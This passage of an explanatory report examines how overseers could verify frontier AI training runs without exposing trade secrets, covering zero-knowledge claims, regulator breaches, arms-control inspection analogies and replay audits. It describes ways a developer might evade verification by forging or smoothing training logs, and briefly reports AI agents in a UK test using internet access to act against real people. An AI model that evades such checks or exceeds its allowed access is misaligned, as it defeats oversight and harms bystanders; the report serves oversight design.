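| Expected capability | Full file: forecasts, small experiments, internal tests | Evaluators can challenge the assumptions | Results that would help a competitor |
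| | Range: between two of the company's risk levels | A safety institute can choose suitable tests | Strength of the next product |
| | Yes/no: likely to give novices serious help with biological weapons? No | Anyone can compare the forecast with later tests | A limit on the model's abilities |
| | Proved yes/no | An overseer knows that the developer applied the agreed forecasting formula | Same as the unproved answer |

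Even a range can reveal a lot when combined with another fact. A competitor who learned that the run would use 80 trillion tokens and between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP could work out that the model would have between about 210 billion and 2.1 trillion active weights. The full file would give the competitor the exact number.

Before a training run starts, there is no computation to prove anything about. The developer can commit to a plan and prove that the plan stays below a limit, but it could then train a different model. The proof is useful mainly if someone later checks the run against the plan.

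*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to training data into levels. At the lowest, developers describe what they collected and how they processed it. At higher levels, they might answer whether a particular document is in the dataset, share some samples, or open the whole dataset. Yes/no answers about particular documents can help an author look for a particular book, but they are much less useful to a regulator worried about biological weapons, who would need to know in advance which documents to ask about.

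The answers can mislead as well. An inspector might search for a passage word for word and find nothing because the dataset contains only a paraphrase or translation of it. Similarly, a proof that every sample passed a filter would not show that the filter worked well.

Some designs already limit what the overseer learns. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme for proving how a developer further trained an existing model. The verifier sees only hashes, certain budgets and the fact that the developer followed the agreed data policy. If the overseer needs more, as with export-controlled data, the developer can reveal coarse counts without revealing which examples they include.

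Expected capability is the hardest of the three to prove, because a forecast may depend on an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) showed in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such claims cannot in general be proved in zero knowledge unless whoever supplies the opinion or test result signs it cryptographically.

### How small answers add up

A series of yes/no answers can reveal a number almost exactly, even though each answer reveals very little. Suppose a regulator knows that a planned run will use between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. It first asks whether the figure is above 10^26, the midpoint in powers of ten. For the imagined run of 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the answer is yes, so the regulator asks about 10^26.5, or roughly 3.2 × 10^26. This time the answer is no, and it next tries 10^26.25.

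Each answer halves the range of possible exponents. After n answers, the highest value that is still possible exceeds the lowest by a factor of:

100^(1/2^n)

After five answers the factor is about 1.15, so the regulator knows the figure to within about 15%. After ten it is 100^(1/1024), or about 1.0045, a spread of less than half a percent. This is more precise than the EU's two significant figures, since 2.9 × 10^26 could stand for anything from 2.85 to 2.95 × 10^26, a spread of about 3.5%.

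Each zero-knowledge proof hides everything except its answer, but the answers together reveal the underlying number. In one respect, proofs make the leak worse, because a spy can trust proved answers more than a developer's unsupported statements.

Recipients can also pool what they know. If three agencies each ask three questions and share the answers, each agency has nine answers. Asking one question repeatedly also reveals more than asking it once. If the developer can prove on day 30 that a run has used less than 10^26 FLOP, but can no longer prove it on day 35, the run's average speed must be between about 3.3 and 3.9 × 10^19 operations per second. That would help an outsider estimate how many chips the developer has.

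The simplest protection is to fix the questions in advance and ask every developer the same ones. Ten thresholds, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, divide the range from 10^25 to 10^27 into eleven intervals, and the answers reveal only which interval a run falls in. The top of each interval is about 52% above the bottom. Ten fixed questions leak far less than ten questions that the regulator chooses one at a time, each based on the previous answer.

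Developers and overseers could also agree on a maximum number of questions, counted across all recipients. Another protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. Bluemke and colleagues note that it strictly limits the chance that someone can recover an individual data point. It suits statistics about many people better than a figure for one company's compute. If that figure is close to a legal limit, enough noise to hide it could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

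### Narrow claims or open research?

The first reason to ask for narrow claims is that developers and states are more likely to accept them. A developer has less reason to resist a rule if it can comply without revealing its training recipe. Two rival states might exchange yes/no answers even if neither would let the other read its files. Narrow claims could also make refusals more informative. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* (2026) argues that when a check carries no significant risk, a party that declines it reveals that it has something to hide. This holds only if the party believes the check is safe. A government might refuse only because it suspected a back door in the checking software.

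The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) applies the narrow approach to capabilities. Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, but would not have to explain how they achieved it. However, each company would define in its own safety plan which capabilities counted as major. A government safety institute could make the announcement and keep the company anonymous. Companies would also publish their safety cases, meaning arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive parts removed. The foundation's two contributors disagreed about California's earlier safety bill but agreed that the public cannot debate AI policy sensibly without knowing what companies are building.

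Narrow claims may leave out the facts that matter most. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would keep their systems' written reasoning readable to human supervisors. They would report each system during and after training and commit to every checkpoint. Each system would need approval before any use, even inside the company, and certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, would be forbidden.

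A model's total training FLOP is weak evidence of whether a developer complies with any of these rules. A developer could stay well below a compute threshold and still build a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, or use an approved model for fraud. Cankaya therefore wants monitoring equipment to record enough evidence to identify every computation in a data centre.

This objection to coarse evidence doesn't rule out narrow answers. In Cankaya's design, the detailed records stay in the developer's facility, and the other side receives only an answer in a format both agreed on beforehand. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks readers whether recording every computation is too ambitious. Total FLOP is still the right fact for some rules, such as a cap on the size of runs, although the verifier would also need assurance that no hidden training took place.

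Questions agreed beforehand can miss a danger that nobody thought to ask about. AI 2040, a scenario built around a US–Chinese agreement to slow AI development and make it safer, instead proposes total research transparency. Nearly all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs would become public almost at once. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres and run their own experiments on half-trained models. The weights, some datasets and some training settings would stay inside the data centres, where no human could read them directly.

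Supporters of making AI research public give several reasons. Most of the technical experts with the latest information now work for the companies that governments are trying to regulate. If the research were public, independent scientists could find mistakes in a company's safety case, and many more people could work on making the models safe. Companies would also have less reason to race, because competitors would immediately see any new method. For example, a developer might be less tempted to abandon readable reasoning for a small gain in performance if it had to share the gain and still bear the added risk. Cheating would also be harder, since a cheater can't easily predict what thousands of outside analysts will look for in the logs.

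A secret project could use the published methods. Supporters of total transparency acknowledge this but consider poor regulation a greater danger than secret projects. They also doubt that anyone can keep algorithms secret. They very roughly estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, and 47% if auditors worked on site and published redacted reports. Keeping researchers and auditors inside the data centres, with no way to send information out, might reduce the leak to 14%. If these guesses are about right, publishing everything gives away less than it first appears to. The supporters would like security experts to make better estimates.

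The protection for the weights also looks weaker than the proposal needs. Information could leave the research data centres at up to about one megabyte per second, and at that speed the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 18 days to send. The limit would therefore depend on other safeguards, including a public copy of everything sent out, where analysts might notice disguised weights.

The plan's supporters acknowledge that leading companies would probably oppose it, because their algorithms are their main advantage. Some companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could not keep the results private. The plan depends on a prior agreement too, because a country that published its methods alone would help its rivals. Public logs could be incomplete, so the plan would still need verification. AI 2040 relies on American and Chinese auditors and monitoring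 devices to make sure that companies record everything.

Evidence from existing disclosure rules suggests that publishing more information does not automatically help anyone. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in rules about training data, including a specification gap between a rule's purpose and the facts it requires. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general description of their datasets, including whether they contain personal information. A person who wants to know whether a developer used their data needs a yes-or-no answer about particular documents, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to give one.

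There is a gap between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Nutrition labels, to which supporters often compare data disclosure, have a poor record of accuracy. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. It and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it, and the state consumer law that would probably apply allows penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A truthful disclosure could also expose a company to a copyright lawsuit, which gives it a reason to be vague.

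Finally, the impact gap is between disclosure and any change in behaviour. American borrowers can face as many as 50 disclosure forms for a federal home loan, more than most people can absorb. After a US law required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies faced less risk from reporting too much than too little. Shen and colleagues studied public rules about data, so their findings may not apply fully to confidential reports about a planned run. Still, the findings suggest that a general promise of openness will achieve little unless someone has the skill and authority to use the disclosed information. A yes/no claim can also achieve little if it answers a question that no official needs to ask. Shen and colleagues advise starting from one clear objective, requiring the facts that serve it, and avoiding requirements that nobody can check.

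Auditors can ask unexpected questions without everything being published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so they can examine a company's internal use of AI, information security and safety decisions, as well as its released products. An auditor who found something odd in a training plan could investigate further, which a fixed list of yes/no questions would not allow. *Auditor in a box* (2026) describes an attempt to replace some of this human access with an open-source language model. The model runs inside a protected area of a chip and carries out only commands that both sides have agreed on, using the developer's private files. Human auditors can decide for themselves what to look at next, but they still remember the private information after the audit.

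## How safe are a developer's secrets once an oversight party holds them?

Under most oversight rules, the developer hands over its documents or lets officials read them, and a law or contract forbids the recipients to pass them on. This protection depends on how trustworthy the recipients' staff are and how secure their computers are, and several public bodies have lost confidential company files in recent years.

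### How confidential files get out

Hackers are the most obvious threat, but an employee or contractor may also leak a file on purpose. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax authority, gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. In January 2024, a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, long after news organisations had published details from the records.

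A competitor or journalist may request a file under a public-records law, and a party to a lawsuit may persuade a court to order its release. An official who has read a developer's training recipe may also take a job with a rival. AI agencies are particularly exposed to this because developers want to hire people who can judge a training plan.

Another agency may want the information for a different purpose. A safety regulator that learns where a company got its training data holds evidence that could interest a privacy regulator or a prosecutor. States also have some reason to fear misuse by other states. In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence services had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

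### Regulators that lost companies' secrets

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises large American banks. Fortune (2025) reported that hackers broke into an administrator's account at the OCC and read the emails of about 103 bank regulators for more than a year. CyberScoop reported that they accessed over 150,000 emails, going back to May 2023. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances that the agency used in its examinations. The OCC learned of unusual activity on the account in February 2025, after a warning from a Microsoft security team (OCC, 2025). Its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

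An agency can keep companies' formal filings in a well-protected database and still expose their contents through email, because its staff discuss the filings there. The breach also reduced some of the OCC's access to information. According to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025), JPMorgan and BNY stopped sending it information electronically. Banking Dive added that Bank of America had reportedly done the same, though other banks continued sharing information as before.

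In 2020 hackers attacked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. EMA found that they had got into a single IT application and read documents belonging to other organisations. The attack lasted about two weeks, according to SecurityWeek. *EMA hit by cyberattack, Pfizer-BioNTech documents accessed* (Mezher, 2020) quotes a BioNTech statement that the hackers had not breached its own systems or Pfizer's, so the companies' documents were exposed through the regulator.

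Some of the files later appeared online, and The Independent's *EU regulator* reported that the hackers had altered material before leaking it. An AI developer in the same position might have to deny a forged safety report without being able to publish the real one.

The European Commission, which receives the EU's notices of large training runs, has had two serious security incidents this year. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, traced the first to Trivy, a security-scanning tool. Attackers had tampered with a version of Trivy, which the Commission installed through a normal software update. On 19 March, the attackers used it to obtain a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March. On 28 March, a criminal group published 340 gigabytes of data from the systems behind the Commission's public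 websites, relating to up to 71 clients of the web hosting service. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

The second attack was still under investigation in late November. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the campaign, which the Commission detected on 22 October, exposed the names and email addresses of users of one of its training websites. A month later, a spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had the attack under control. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected a Chinese-backed group. Neither outlet reported any loss of AI developers' files, but the AI Office, which would hold them, is part of the Commission.

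Careful administration would not have prevented every breach. In May 2026 criminals began exploiting a flaw in an Oracle business program two weeks before Oracle released a fix. One victim was the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which serves US insurance regulators. According to SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026), the association says the stolen data included public financial reports and credit ratings of insurers' investments, while the hackers claim they also took personal data.

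The breaches in these cases had several causes, including a compromised administrator's account, a software update that attackers had tampered with, and a flaw that customers could not yet fix. The cases can't be used to estimate how often breaches happen, because years without a breach don't make the news.

### What the law promises

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models as tiered, with the technical documentation reserved for the authorities.

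The EU's confidentiality protections have some gaps. Anyone can ask to see the Commission's documents under the EU's public-access law. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The AI Act also lets the Commission pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

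A developer that thinks a request goes too far may be able to challenge it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2024 decision on trade secrets in competition investigations, in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required disclosure to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" and weighed the investigation's needs against commercial confidentiality. The case did not concern AI, but a developer could use similar reasoning to offer a compute total instead of its full logs.

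California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish. It also provides that the state's Public Records Act does not apply to reports of critical safety incidents or to the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, so journalists and competitors cannot use the Act to obtain them. However, officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but they do not need the developer's consent.

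New York's RAISE Act also allows redactions in published documents. For documents an agency holds, the state's Freedom of Information Law lets officials withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Officials decide what qualifies, and a requester can challenge their decision in court.

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. These penalties may deter a careless official but do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

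Personal data has additional protection in Europe. EU institutions and national authorities may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and may not keep it longer than necessary. A regulator that wanted to check a developer's filter for medical records could ask for the filter's code, some counts and a small sample, but it would struggle to justify taking the whole dataset.

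Competition law restricts what rival developers can share with each other, because they could use private exchanges of costs or release dates to coordinate prices or launches. Belfield argues that a company can avoid this problem by publishing the information or giving it to a government. If rivals need to share something with each other, such as a security method, they can share only what is necessary or go through a third party.

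A company's home government may also decide which foreign overseers receive information. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The request concerned finished models, but a government that restricts access to those would probably restrict training plans too.

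### Would a regulator be as secure as the developer?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines the most widely used scale for AI security. Its five levels are based on which attackers a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
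| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

Belfield suggests that developers tell their governments which security level they have reached. Regulators could report their own level in return. If a developer with Level 4 defences sends its training recipe to an agency that criminals can break into, the recipe has less than Level 3 protection. Level 5 would be hard for any company to reach, since it would require tighter limits on access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff.

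The scale concerns weights, and some of the best defences for weights don't work as well for documents. For example, a developer can limit how much data leaves its cluster. That would slow the theft of a weights file larger than a terabyte, but a three-page recipe would fit within the limit.

Even a regulator that matched the developer's security would add risk, because each extra copy is another target. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing a certain secret in any year, and a regulator with a full copy has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is:

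1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069

The combined risk is about 7%, more than three times the developer's risk alone. If the regulator were as secure as the developer, the combined risk would be about 4%, still nearly double the developer's alone. These percentages are invented for illustration, and the real ones are probably higher for some agencies and lower for others. A regulator may also be a more attractive target than any single company because it holds the secrets of several competitors.

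An agency has some advantages over a developer. It can keep a short document on an offline computer and let only a few people read it, while a developer has to load its weights onto thousands of chips and give many engineers access to its code. Separating systems also seems to have limited the Commission's March breach. The attackers took data from the public websites, but CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved into other accounts.

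Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers some evidence that a specialist evaluator can improve its security quickly. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real people. No one stole a developer's secrets, but a test environment with too much internet access could also leak them. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on tighter internet controls and live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

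Meanwhile, attacks are getting easier to carry out. In a warning quoted by ABC News, CERT-EU says it expects ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool for finding security flaws, to make automated attacks faster, more frequent and more successful.

### Reading files without taking them away

Officials can read sensitive material on the developer's premises, so that their agency holds no copy to lose. Bank supervision already works this way to some extent. In PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, the OCC says that its on-site examiners kept the access they needed after some banks stopped sending files.

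In 2024, during a copyright case, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data at its office, on a computer without an internet connection. The lawyers could take notes but not copies. In a similar case, lawyers for *The New York Times* told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the lawyers' search results. An inspector who works on the developer's machines has to trust the developer to preserve the inspector's work.

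Agencies can also vet their staff and make them wait before joining a competitor, but vetting creates records that need protection too. NDTV Profit's *FBI Agent Homes, Job Titles In Data Hackers Claim To Have Stolen* describes a sample of allegedly stolen data on at least 3,800 current or former FBI employees, including their home addresses and, in some cases, their units. The FBI had not explicitly confirmed a hack, but reporters matched several names and addresses with public records. A spy could use a similar list of AI inspectors to choose whom to bribe or threaten.

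Dividing information among officials limits what any one of them can reveal. An agency might show one official a run's compute total and another its token count, so that neither could calculate the number of active weights. But regulators detect false reports partly by comparing these figures, so at least one trusted person or computer has to see both for that check to work.

### How chemical weapons inspectors protect trade secrets

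The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors. Many plants use secret processes, so the treaty includes an annex on confidentiality. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A routine inspection of a plant works roughly as follows:

1. The state declares the plant and the relevant chemicals, and marks the information it considers confidential. The OPCW restricts each item to staff who need it for their work.
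2. Every inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave the job.
3. When the inspectors arrive, plant staff brief them for up to three hours on the site and its safety rules.
4. The inspectors visit the agreed areas and check the records. If they want a photograph or a sample, plant staff normally take it while the inspectors watch, and the host can keep a duplicate sample.
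5. The inspectors write a report that contains only facts relevant to compliance, and the host state can attach comments.

A member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The host may use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that the inspectors learn nothing else about the plant's products. At a large site, the inspectors might choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. If the host blocks access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

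No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the boldest part of the system has had no real test. Routine inspections have a long record, but governments still don't fully trust them. American law, for example, forbids inspectors to send samples from the United States to foreign laboratories. The treaty also says the OPCW is not liable if its staff break confidentiality, so a company has little hope of compensation from the organisation.

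### How nuclear inspectors count material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian sites into weapons. Its inspections, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A state describes the design of each nuclear plant and keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium there. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's own records, then count, weigh and sample the material. Between visits, seals and cameras help them detect whether anyone has moved it. For each area of a plant, they calculate:

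material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts with 400 kg of nuclear material, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 408 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. For plutonium, the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb.

The accounts contain little information about how a plant works, and the standard safeguards agreement protects design secrets further. If a state considers some design information particularly sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises, so the documents never have to leave. Routine inspectors visit only agreed points in the plant, and a state can object to individual inspectors. At plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, whose design is valuable to companies and bomb-makers, inspectors measure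 what goes in and out and make occasional short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that routine safeguards had missed because access was limited to declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it and uses managed access to protect commercial secrets.

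The IAEA has to protect its own secrets too. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents and used them to prepare its answers to inspectors. An AI developer that stole a regulator's list of planned checks could prepare in the same way.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors at chemical and nuclear plants can often collect evidence without learning trade secrets. A laboratory can detect a banned chemical without knowing how the plant makes its other products, and inspectors can weigh uranium without learning how the centrifuges are designed. In a training run, the same file is often both the evidence and the secret. Redacting the number of active weights, for example, would protect the secret but also remove the evidence.

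Digital files can also be copied perfectly. A visitor to a chemical plant may remember some details of a process, but a visitor to a data centre could in principle leave with the whole product, a leading model's weights, on a pocket-sized drive. The owner may never know, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, whereas stealing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts.

Physical evidence is also harder to fake than training logs. Banned chemicals and enriched uranium leave traces on surfaces that inspectors can find, but a developer can edit a log it has not cryptographically committed to.

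Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and each one can do only so much computing in a day. Baker and colleagues propose checking that a country has declared all the computing done in its known AI data centres, much as the IAEA checks that a plant's nuclear material is all accounted for. An inspector could look for a large gap between the computing a cluster could have done and the work its owner declared. Power meters could help inspectors estimate the total computing done without reading any code.

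Someone or something still has to examine the data, the code and the weights to check what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraint could itself compromise sensitive information. They recommend that both sides vet any monitoring device before it goes into a data centre, because a spy could hide a transmitter in a device that can read a cluster's traffic.

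## Can a sample of the training be re-run in a sealed room instead of handing over the files?

Counting chips and reading power meters can show how much computing a data centre did, but not what it computed. To find that out without reading all the files, an overseer can have part of the work repeated. Training lends itself to this because each gradient step depends only on the current weights and optimizer state, the next batch of data and the settings. Anyone who has these can start in the middle of a run, carry out a few steps and see whether the result agrees with the developer's records. Researchers call this replay. In its most protective form it works as follows:

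1. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, the order of the data and the settings, and commits to them by giving the verifier their hashes.
2. After the developer has committed to the whole record, the verifier picks parts of it at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those parts into computers in a sealed room that has no connection to the outside.
4. The computers check the files against the hashes, re-run those parts and compare the results with the recorded ones.
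5. The verifier receives one of two answers, "matches" or "does not match".

If a fraction p of the recorded steps is false and the verifier checks n steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of exposing a record in which 1% of the steps are false. Cankaya points out that this chance does not depend on the length of the run. DeepSeek's run of about 350,000 steps would need no more checks than a run of 35,000, and 300 checks would cover fewer than one in a thousand of its steps.

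Sampling is much worse at finding rare changes. If a developer falsified a single step out of 350,000, those 300 checks would have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues note in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Replay is therefore better for checking rules about the bulk of a run, such as how much computing it used, than rules about individual data points.

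### From proof-of-learning to Shavit's design

Re-running a sample of the training began as a way to settle disputes about who owned a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a trainer save its intermediate weights and a list of the batches it used. If someone stole the model, the owner could show this record to a court, which would re-run a few steps of its choice. The record could also show that a hired contractor had done the training it charged for. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a convincing record from the finished weights would take at least as much computing as the training itself. Later researchers found forgeries that took less computing and passed the original checks.

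A developer with something to hide is a more dangerous forger than a thief because it starts with the true record and, if it is a government, might be willing to spend twice the cost of a forbidden run to conceal it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system designed for such opponents, which ties the developer's record to physical chips.

Under this design, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would occasionally pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. If the timing were predictable, the developer could load false weights just before each copy was made. The developer would keep the copies, and the chip would store a hash of each one. The developer would also keep a training transcript consisting of the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. Inspectors would later visit a random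 sample of chips, read the stored hashes and ask for a transcript that led to the weights behind each hash.

Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections needed rises with the stock of chips and falls as the runs of interest get larger.

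The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then load the real files into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The cluster would re-run selected segments, check the transcript against the agreed rules and report whether it passed, without showing inspectors the transcript itself. This earliest version of the sealed room assumes that two rivals can find chips they both trust.

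The design also needs rules about what counts as an honest run. Otherwise, a developer could stay below a compute limit by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that an inspector can recompute the starting point. Other problems had no ready answer in 2023. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and firmware could not easily distinguish training a model from simulating the climate.

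### Checking which data the developer used

A developer who can choose the order of the training data, or craft samples, can steer a fake run towards weights it already has. To prevent this when a training transcript is checked, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes computing the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one sample completely changes the order, so the developer cannot adjust a false dataset until it produces those weights.

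The second tool works because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier takes 1% of the data from each segment and measures how well the checkpoints before and after that segment predict it. If the developer invented a checkpoint, for example by averaging two real ones, the usual improvement is missing. Together the new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, so a verifier can run them on every segment and replay only the suspicious ones in full.

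Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 124 million weights. Their tests detected when a developer skipped some of the declared data or joined two separate runs together. The memory test could not detect undeclared extra data, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of text the verifier doesn't know about. It missed computer code that the researchers secretly added, amounting to 5% of one segment. But the weights had moved unusually far between two checkpoints, and re-running the segment exposed the addition, though smaller additions could still go undetected.

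The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, because the data do not exist until the run produces them. This gap was modest in 2023 but has grown, as recent gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, where developers use reinforcement learning heavily. The method also requires the verifier to see the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues left protecting these to future work and suggested using a sealed cluster like Shavit's.

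### Why honest replays can disagree

A replay is only useful if an honest developer's results come out the same the second time. Ordinary training software does not guarantee this, because computers round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more figures, but they split long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Each small difference feeds into the next step, so two honest copies of a run diverge.

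One answer is to accept a result that is close enough. Jia's and Choi's methods measure the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights and set a tolerance. However, *OVIG* describes single distance measurements as vulnerable to attacks that exploit a generous tolerance, especially over long stretches of training. Its method compares gradients, and sets the limit by measuring how much honest replays differ on mixed hardware.

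The other answer is to make the arithmetic identical everywhere. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion weights this way. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of chip. It avoids the instruction that combines multiplication and addition, because that instruction rounds once where separate operations round twice. Some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so the software makes every chip do so. It computes each random number from a seed and a position, and keeps the data in the same order however many chips take part. Anyone can replay any step of the run on one ordinary machine and get the same bits.

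Gensyn published everything, including the dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so its project does not protect any secrets. But exactly reproducible arithmetic would make a sealed room much simpler, because the computers inside could compare two hashes and nobody would have to argue about whether a small difference was evidence of cheating.

Exactly reproducible training is slower because operations must run in a fixed order instead of the order the hardware would otherwise use. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but Kimi K3 has 200 times as many weights as the largest of these.

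Cankaya thinks developers can avoid most of this slowdown. Developers would record the type of chip, the software versions, the batch sizes and how they divided the work. The verifier's computers would then imitate the original chips' rounding in the original order. He has demonstrated this for a finished model with 4 billion weights answering prompts, but not for training.

### What a replay costs

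To check one step, the verifier must restore the last checkpoint before it and re-run the steps in between. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking one random step means re-running about 50 on average. Checking 300 steps would mean re-running about 15,000, or roughly 4% of a run as long as DeepSeek's.

At that scale, 4% is a lot of computing. By the rule of thumb, one step of DeepSeek's larger model takes up to 6 × 49 billion × 94.4 million, or about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, and at 40% of that speed it would need about 19 hours for one step. The whole check would occupy 1,000 such chips for 12 days.

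Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computing needed to re-run the stretch between two of them, but takes more storage. For a model the size of Kimi K3, one checkpoint every 100 steps over 350,000 steps would take up about 5.5 petabytes, even without the optimizer state. Choi and colleagues suggested a way to partly avoid both problems. The verifier would choose a stretch and ask the developer to re-run it on the developer's cluster, saving checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter stretches between those checkpoints and repeat the request, until the stretch was small enough to re-run on its own machines.

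The verifier might also use the developer's logs to choose which parts to re-run. Xia and colleagues had auditors look mainly at steps where the logs showed unusual changes in the loss or the weights, while still picking some steps at random. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate. For skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random picks. Only 1 of 15 skipped updates fell in the suspicious group, compared with 9 of 15 learning-rate changes. The researchers also knew which attacks they had planted when they set the number of checks, which gave the auditor an advantage in these comparisons. A developer that was really cheating could smooth its logs to hide unusual changes.

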